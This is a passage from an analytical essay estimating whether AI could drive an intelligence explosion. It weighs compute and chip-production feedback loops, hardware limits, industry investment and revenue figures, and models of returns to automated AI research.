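where *αI* is the system's own contribution, *β* is the contribution of outside researchers and *R* is recalcitrance. If *R* is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also rises in a straight line with intelligence, as *γI* + *δ*, the rate of growth approaches *α*/*γ* and intelligence grows only linearly.

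To show why recalcitrance might rise, Benthall looked at prediction, which he considered part of any kind of intelligence. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, by calculating faster, or by starting from better assumptions or better data. Once its calculations are perfectly accurate, they can't improve further, and hardware limits their speed. Choosing better assumptions requires evidence, which is a form of data. Benthall concluded that a self-improving system would above all need faster hardware and better data. It has to get both from its environment, and if they become harder to find as it improves, the explosion may never happen.

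The argument applies even more directly to a system with fixed software, which has no other way to improve. But the conclusion depends on how fast recalcitrance rises, which Benthall didn't estimate. If it rises only as the square root of intelligence, intelligence eventually grows as the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth but faster than the linear growth in his argument.

With a poorly scaling system, the reinvesting firm described earlier can grow its compute faster than exponentially only if chip prices barely rise as it buys more. If the value of its work grows as compute to the power of 0.05, this requires that doubling its compute raise the price of chips by less than 3.5%. With an exponent of 0.45, the price could rise by up to 37%.

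The recent accounts of Anthropic, which makes Claude, suggest that costs can rise by more than that in the short run. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's loss in the third quarter of 2026 to compute it bought at short notice. According to HeadTopics' *アンソロピック11月19日にIPO 公開価格1株70〜78ドル、最大644億ドル調達へ* (2026), a Japanese news summary, Anthropic had reserved most of its compute at fixed prices, and any compute beyond that was more expensive. But over longer periods, the same amount of computation has become much cheaper because chipmakers have kept improving their chips.

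### Better chips and more factories

Forethought distinguishes two hardware loops that could lower these costs or increase the supply. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines TSMC uses). The same number of factories can then produce better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also take over the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

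| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Time lag | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to make the chips | Years to build new factories |
| Estimated chance that the loop accelerates by itself | about 65% | about 80% |
| Room to increase compute | about a millionfold | about 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and its estimates of the chances of acceleration leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The estimates also assume that AI has already taken over the work. Forethought expects AI to take over production last, which needs advanced robots. Chip research is mostly done on computers, but it relies on specialised knowledge that researchers pass on to apprentices, and someone has to test the results in the physical world.

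The estimate for chip technology is based on past hardware research, in which each doubling of all inputs led to about five doublings of computation per dollar. AI would increase only the intellectual labour, not the laboratories and equipment, and progress may slow as chips approach physical limits. Forethought still thinks it likely that each doubling of labour would more than double computation per dollar, which is the condition for acceleration.

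More compute could help a poorly scaling system, because it can double its research labour by running twice as many copies. The copies can design better chips, which run still more copies, even if no copy becomes more capable. But the system must already be good enough to do chip research, and its copies must not duplicate each other's work much more than human researchers do. If it isn't good enough, it must first become more capable, which takes a lot of compute for a system that scales poorly.

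The argument for production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and if they also improve the robots' design, output more than doubles. Scarce minerals could slow this down, but Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for past shortages. It also points out that fruit flies, and therefore their brains, can double in number within days, but acknowledges that making general-purpose chips might take longer.

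The time lags matter more at first. Suppose each round doubles the output of chips and takes three years. A 100,000-fold increase would take nearly 17 doublings, or about 50 years. If each round took 20% less time than the one before, the same increase would take about 15 years. Forethought expects AI to shorten the lags in this way, and in one of its scenarios the explosion begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later.

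### How much the physical limits allow

Forethought estimates that chips could become about a hundred times better within the current paradigm and a million times better if they approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed for an irreversible step of computation. Reversible computing might go further. Capturing all of the sun's energy would allow a billion times as much production as energy on Earth allows. The table converts these factors into capability gains, using the exponents from Ord's accuracy measure (0.05) and the time-horizon comparison (0.45).

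| Source of compute | Total increase | Gain with an exponent of 0.05 | Gain with an exponent of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips within the current paradigm | 10^2 | 1.3 times | 8 times |
| Chips near Landauer's limit | 10^6 | 2 times | 500 times |
| Also more production with energy captured on Earth | 10^11 | 3.5 times | 89,000 times |
| Also all the sun's energy | 10^20 | 10 times | a billion times |

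Nobody has measured a scaling curve over anything like 20 orders of magnitude, so the last rows are only extrapolations. Still, with an exponent of 0.05, even a system that captured all the sun's energy would become only ten times as capable, measured in the unit to which the exponent applies. That might be enough to transform the world if small gains in accuracy are very valuable, but if they aren't, no amount of hardware could make up for it.

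The nearer limits are less certain. In 2023, the magazine Asterisk reported that the cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011 and that chipmakers would be able to keep shrinking transistors for less than a decade. It added that workarounds such as stacking transistors in layers might fit at least ten times as many on a chip by 2030.

Memory looked like a harder problem. Over 20 years, the speed of calculation had risen 90,000-fold but the speed of reading from memory only 30-fold. Stacked memory was faster but cost about $120 per gigabyte instead of $3, and heat limited the number of layers. If memory were the limiting factor, Asterisk calculated, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 by December 2025. A version number is a poor measure of compute, but memory evidently hasn't slowed progress as much as that calculation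 suggested.

### How fast supply is growing

Most new AI hardware goes into the data centres of a few companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to invest $720–740 billion for the whole year. This money also pays for buildings, power supplies and warehouses, so it doesn't measure compute directly. Better chips increase the compute per dollar, while higher prices reduce it.

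Some of the delays are physical. Microsoft lowered its forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late. 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says this only affected timing and Microsoft hadn't cut its plans. It also reports that Oracle plans to add seven gigawatts of data-centre capacity and to have over ten, roughly three times its current capacity, by the end of its 2028 fiscal year. One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 American homes, so expansion on this scale needs a lot of new electricity as well as chips.

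Funding is also getting tighter. According to a Turkish news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), the four companies invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $498 billion in operating cash. In the same period a year earlier, they invested $257.4 billion and took in $401.7 billion. Investment nearly doubled while operating cash grew by 24%, so investment can't keep growing at that rate without borrowing, new money from shareholders or much higher income.

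Analysts expect more borrowing. Bank of America estimates that the large data-centre companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow can cover, according to an Italian report, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If these are the same four companies, their investment would grow by about 60%, which would be very fast for an industry of this size but slower than in 2026.

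The money comes mainly from advertising, online shopping, business software and cloud services, not from revenue that AI systems generate. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That is about a fifteenth of what the four companies invested over the same period. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. So far, the growth in compute depends largely on what investors and cloud companies expect AI to earn later.

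### An illustrative estimate of the loop gain

We can roughly estimate whether higher revenue could pay for the next increase in compute. The estimate is only illustrative, because it combines uncertain figures that weren't collected for this purpose.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines AI models' results on many benchmarks into a single score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the current rate at 15 points a year. It also observed that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score.

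Suppose that effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation for time horizons. One year's growth then gives about 15 points. A developer with fixed software would have to get all of this growth from hardware, so 15 points would take 15 to 30 times as many chips. If it spends a constant share of its revenue on renting them at a constant price, then

loop gain = ln(growth in revenue) / ln(growth in compute needed)

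This is ln 10 / ln 15, or 0.85, at the lower end and ln 10 / ln 30, or 0.68, at the upper end. Ten times the revenue can't quite pay for 15 times the compute, so the loop slows down.

Cheaper chips could drive rapid growth even if the loop gain is below one and the revenue loop can't sustain itself, as long as the market keeps growing and manufacturers can supply the chips. If the price of compute halves, the developer can rent twice as much for the same money. The extra compute improves capability, which brings in more revenue to pay for more compute, and so on. The amount of compute the developer can afford eventually grows by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − *g*)), where *g* is the loop gain. That factor is about nine for a gain of 0.68 and about a hundred for a gain of 0.85.

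### How the estimate depends on software progress

The growth of effective compute is the least reliable number, as in the calculation for time horizons. With hardware growing fourfold a year, different estimates of software progress imply very different loop gains.

| Growth in software efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 1.11 |
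| 2.5-fold | 10-fold | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | 14-fold | 0.87 |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 0.62 |
| 50-fold | 200-fold | 0.43 |

The 3.5-fold estimate comes from Whitfill and colleagues. The twofold, tenfold and fiftyfold estimates span the range in Epoch AI's review. The Forethought essay cites another Epoch AI estimate, that total effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would make the loop gain exactly one.

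The compute loop looks stronger if software progress has been slower, because hardware must then have produced more of the past gains. If software progress is rapid, a developer with fixed software would need far more chips to keep up.

Epoch AI's data also suggest that the higher estimates of the loop gain may be too optimistic for a system limited to old methods. Among models without the long reasoning that OpenAI introduced in 2024, the best scores rose by only six points a year. At that rate, a 15-point gain takes two and a half years. If effective compute still grew 15- to 30-fold a year, the loop gain would be only 0.27 to 0.34. This range is probably too low, since developers put much of their effort into reasoning models after 2024. But it shows that the estimate depends heavily on whether developers can adopt new methods.

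### Whether revenue follows capability

The AI Futures Project warns that its relation between capability and revenue leaves out other causes of growth, such as higher profit margins or a larger share of compute for serving customers. Revenue may also stop rising exponentially with the ECI. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for several years, but the group expects this growth to slow, and its median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year.

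If 15 points increase revenue only five- to sevenfold, the loop gain falls to between 0.47 and 0.72. It would exceed one only if effective compute grew less than sevenfold a year. Software could then improve at most 1.75-fold a year, which is below even the low end of Epoch AI's range.

Anthropic's results support the expectation of slower growth. Its revenue rose by about 150% in the second quarter of 2026 but by only about 50% in the third, to $17 billion, which was still twelve times the revenue of a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company also returned to an operating loss that quarter. According to Goel, in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*, revenue at the end of October was running at about $81 billion a year, $10 billion more than a month before.

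Growth of this kind must eventually slow because the economy is finite. Three more tenfold increases would take Anthropic's revenue from $81 billion to $81 trillion, over two thirds of the world's 2025 output of $118 trillion. An intelligence explosion might enlarge the economy considerably, but revenue would then depend on how fast AI could produce goods and services rather than on how many customers switch to it.

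Revenue could also change independently of capability. One reader of the AI Futures Project's forecast pointed out that if several competing companies offer similar models, revenue can fall no matter how much capability rises. A second reader suspected that much of the revenue in 2026 comes from large companies' trial projects and from customers whose suppliers help finance their purchases. Such revenue could grow even if the models hardly improved.

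A single developer that gains 15 points while its rivals don't improve may also take many of their customers and earn more than ten times as much as before. But the past figures come from years when all the leading developers improved together, so they are weak evidence about a developer that gets ahead alone by buying more compute.

### Whether developers reinvest their revenue

For the loop gain, it is enough that developers spend a constant share of their revenue on compute, even a small one, because spending then grows by the same factor as revenue. Anthropic's share, however, fell from about 200% in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion between those periods, while its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books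 on what it costs* (2026).

On a log scale, spending on compute grew only half as much as revenue. If that continued, the loop gain would fall from 0.68–0.85 to about 0.34–0.43. But in 2025, investors were paying for compute that revenue couldn't yet cover, so some decline in compute's share of revenue was to be expected. That share can't keep falling for long if Anthropic wants to continue expanding.

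Anthropic's contracts suggest that the share will rise again. Mint reports that the company has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, with about half due by the end of 2030. That half comes to roughly $110 billion a year, more than the company's annual revenue at the October rate. Investors can cover the difference for a while. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, says that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

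Outside money can keep a compute loop going even if its gain is below one, but only as long as investors expect later returns. Money also can't make chips available sooner. Anthropic had plenty of cash but still paid for expensive short-term compute, which suggests that supply limited it at least as much as money did. If the hardware used for training keeps growing fourfold a year, a 15- to 30-fold increase takes about two to two and a half years. A developer with fixed software would therefore take at least twice as long as today's developers to gain the next 15 points, even if it could afford all the chips.

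## Using compute to find software that scales better

A developer whose AI system scales poorly can run it as a researcher on the chips the developer already has, looking for software that uses them better, instead of spending two years collecting more chips for the next small gain. The gains from better software may be large. In chess, 25 years of software improvements added far more playing strength than a 200-fold increase in compute gave an old program.

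If the search succeeds, the successor runs different code, so any acceleration that follows comes from the software loop and not from compute alone. The new software doesn't have to be a new model. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that people can solve completely. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models, but a developer looking for improvements without training a new model would care more about the higher one. It isn't clear from the scores alone whether the second harness also used more compute, so software may not explain the whole gain.

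### Researchers that run on chips

The number of automated researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one needs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit, roughly a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of two million to 200 million.

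That estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert needs no more compute to run than today's systems. A poorly scaling system might need far more. Forethought considers the possibility that the first system able to automate AI research needs thousands of seconds of thought to match one second of an expert's. If each AI researcher used a thousand times as many tokens, the same compute would run 20,000 of them instead of 20 million. That would still be a large staff, since leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, but it would use all of OpenAI's inference compute and leave none for customers.

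If each AI researcher initially needs a lot of compute, the software loop starts later, but that doesn't determine whether it accelerates. Software that halves the compute per researcher doubles the number of researchers, whether from 20,000 to 40,000 or from 20 million to 40 million. Whether the loop then accelerates depends on how hard the next halving is.

### Returns to research effort

Economists describe this difficulty with the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can support twice as much research, whether by running more copies of the AI or better ones.

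Writing for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate *r* with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers than the last, because researchers find the easy improvements first.

| Returns to research | Papers for the first three doublings | Months for each doubling |
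|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.63 | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| *r* = 1 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| *r* = 1.71 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

If *r* is below one, the work gets harder faster than the staff grows, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly one, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. If *r* is above one, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the last row the doubling times add up to eight months. Physical limits would push *r* below one before the series finished.

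Progress can still be fast for a while when *r* is below one. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing further. If *r* is 3, successive doublings take 30, 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

Chan and colleagues write the same idea as an equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) · *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the amount of research labour, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *λ* is the duplication exponent for parallel researchers. If labour grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate of software is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). This rate rises over time if *λ* is larger than *β*, or equivalently if *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1.

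Labour grows in proportion to *A* if the developer uses every gain in efficiency to run more copies. The developer could instead use better training methods to produce a more capable model. Chan and colleagues assume that labour then grows just as fast, but they call this assumption potentially questionable.

If better training methods act like extra compute, and a researcher's output grows as compute to the power *a*, then research labour grows only as *A*^*a*, where *A* is software efficiency. The loop then accelerates only if *r*, the returns to research, exceeds 1/*a*. That threshold is 2.2 for an exponent of 0.45 and 20 for an exponent of 0.05. For a system that scales poorly, it would be better to use the efficiency gains to run more copies, as long as the copies can do the research.

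### Estimates from past research

*r* can be estimated before research is automated, because human researchers face the same diminishing returns. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last, for language models, lies entirely above one.

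Eth and Davidson also cite central estimates of *r* from outside modern AI: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. They concluded that *r* is probably above one, so AI systems that fully automate AI research could create much more advanced successors within months on the same hardware.

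They consider two obstacles, that fixed hardware limits the number of experiments and that training each new model takes time. They argue that neither obstacle has to stop the acceleration, because with better algorithms both experiments and training runs need less compute. Chan and colleagues are less sure that this holds for training, which can take three months or more. A developer could keep improving one model after its initial training instead of starting again, but nobody knows how much that would improve it.

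Even if *r* is above one, the acceleration may be slow. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so if the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, which is hard to reconcile with the usual expectation that researchers duplicate each other's work. If *λ* were 0.5 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 44 months.

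The historical estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly while researchers made the improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example in which

capability = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

with *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *T* for training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. Someone who studied only years in which both quantities grew could easily overestimate what new algorithms would do on fixed hardware.

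The transformer is a milder real example, because its advantage over older networks grows with scale. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because their computers kept growing. With fixed hardware, they might look for different ones. Most estimates of *r* also leave out improvements made after pre-training and in the programs around a model, so the true value would be higher.

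### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A million automated researchers may still have to wait for the results of their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute used for experiments. The table shows how much more research gets done when labour grows but experimental compute doesn't, assuming the standard formula gives both equal weight.

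| Elasticity *σ* | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 330 | 320,000 |

If *σ* is below one, research effort can't grow past a limit, and the software loop accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If they did, even a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which seems implausible. If *σ* is above one, the condition is still *r* > 1. If *σ* is exactly one, *r* has to exceed one divided by labour's share of the research budget. If that share is a third, *r* has to exceed 3, which is well above Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

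In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data on staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

In their baseline analysis, companies used about 2.6% more research compute per employee for every 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look like good substitutes.

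Their other analysis counts experiments near the size of the company's largest models instead of counting operations. If the price of an operation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. In the data, such experiments became more expensive relative to staff, but companies didn't replace them with staff. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

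The two results conflict because compute got cheaper per operation but more expensive per full-size experiment. Which one applies depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments, and the data don't show whether they can. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. The baseline result is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line of one, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

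The search for software that scales better may depend on large experiments more than most research does. A better exponent may barely show in small models, and a modest error in measuring the slope on them leads to a large error in predicting performance at full size. Buying more chips doesn't automatically help, because if a developer gets ten times the compute but its largest model and each experiment also use ten times as much, it can run only as many full-size experiments as before.

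Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures. But the clearest known improvement in the scaling exponent came from a new architecture, the transformer. The software loop may therefore begin with one-time efficiency gains, some of which run out quickly. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The processes that AI can't improve also limit overall efficiency, as in Amdahl's law.

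### More copies and better copies

The equations so far treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides AI research into tasks that all contribute to the result. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute, so getting better at a task AI could already do counts as a gain in efficiency.

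If AI becomes more efficient but can't do more kinds of tasks, humans remain the bottleneck. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, an AI that can do half of the tasks can increase research effort at most sixfold, even if it costs nothing to run. For an AI that can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Making AI more capable without making it more efficient doesn't increase the total workforce, because the same chips have to cover the additional tasks.

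Each side has its own returns to research, and both must exceed one for acceleration to sustain itself with fixed hardware and human staff. Tadepalli combines four estimates of past progress and finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by the logarithm of the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

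Tadepalli's estimate of the capability return starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, then estimates the share of research work that longer horizons automate by fitting a curve to the lengths of METR's test tasks. On this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The curve depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and METR chose them as tests, so they may not represent the work of an AI company.

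Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges for the uncertain inputs. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws. Only the efficiency return fell short in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges chosen.

The finding that efficiency is the more likely constraint is more robust, because the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. But the rate of efficiency progress is the most uncertain input. It is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on the falling cost of running models at a fixed score. Using that estimate alone would raise the efficiency return to 1.36, while using only the estimate that counts improvements that help equally at every scale would lower it to 0.10.

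The conclusion about efficiency may not hold for a system that scales poorly. Suppose software progress multiplies effective compute by about 3.5 each year, an estimate from Whitfill and colleagues that Tadepalli also uses. If the length of tasks the system can do grows as effective compute to the power *a*, Tadepalli's other baseline figures give a capability return of about 5*a*. The return is 2.2 with the exponent of 0.45 from the Llama and Qwen models, but only 0.25 with an exponent of 0.05. If the exponent is below about 0.2, the system would learn new kinds of research too slowly to sustain the acceleration, however little compute each copy needed.

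Tadepalli's model includes only the inference compute that runs automated researchers and leaves out the compute for experiments and for training better models. If experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second analysis suggests, the loop could stall even if both returns are above one.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's current strength without assuming that AI has automated all research. They multiply three quantities: the return to research, the increase in research effort from a more capable model, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. The loop sustains acceleration if the product exceeds one.

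They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. They use 1 for the return to research because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. A one-point gain in the index therefore has to increase research effort by about 15% for the product to reach one.

The best evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas studies from early 2025 found no clear benefit. The best Claude models gained 16 points in between, so each point added about 9% to productivity. The product is then 0.56, just over half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker, but they also think the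 effect per point is growing.

The return to research matters just as much. If it were 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the same survey would give a product of 1.07. That estimate counts only labour as an input, so it may not belong in this formula, but the example shows that a small change in the return can push the product above 1. In a note on METR's website (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

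Chan and colleagues accept that the gains haven't yet reached the threshold but expect newer systems to be close to it. They point out that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. These are the company's own figures, and completing more of the work doesn't necessarily speed up research and development overall by the same proportion.

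Ramez Naam, who made the argument from complexity in 2014, is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. AI could fail at a few hard tasks and still rapidly automate the rest, but in Tadepalli's model those few tasks would hold research back.

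### When both loops run together

The software loop and the compute loop can accelerate together even if neither could alone. Better software brings in more income, which pays for more chips, and the chips help find better software. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if spending on compute and data grows in step with income, whether the loops accelerate depends on the sum of their strengths.

They don't put numbers on the sum, but a rough calculation is possible. By their figures, an improvement of 15 points takes about ten times the effective compute. If the same improvement increases a developer's revenue five- to sevenfold, as in the more cautious estimate of Anthropic's growth, the compute loop has a gain of 0.70 to 0.85. Adding 0.56 for the software loop gives 1.26 to 1.41, which is enough for an acceleration.

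The total is sensitive to the fourfold productivity figure. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that also held for AI research, the software loop would contribute only 0.14 to 0.28, and the total would be 0.84 to 1.13. Income can also pay for more experiments and automated researchers, which would raise the total. But buying and installing chips takes much longer than changing code, so acceleration could be slow at first even if the total is above one.

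All of these figures depend on how much capability rises with effective compute. If a system gained half as many points from the same increase, both loops would be half as strong, and the more favourable total would fall from 1.26–1.41 to 0.63–0.70. To bring the total back above one, the system would have to find software with a better scaling curve, or enough efficiency gains to run many more copies that are already good enough to do the research.
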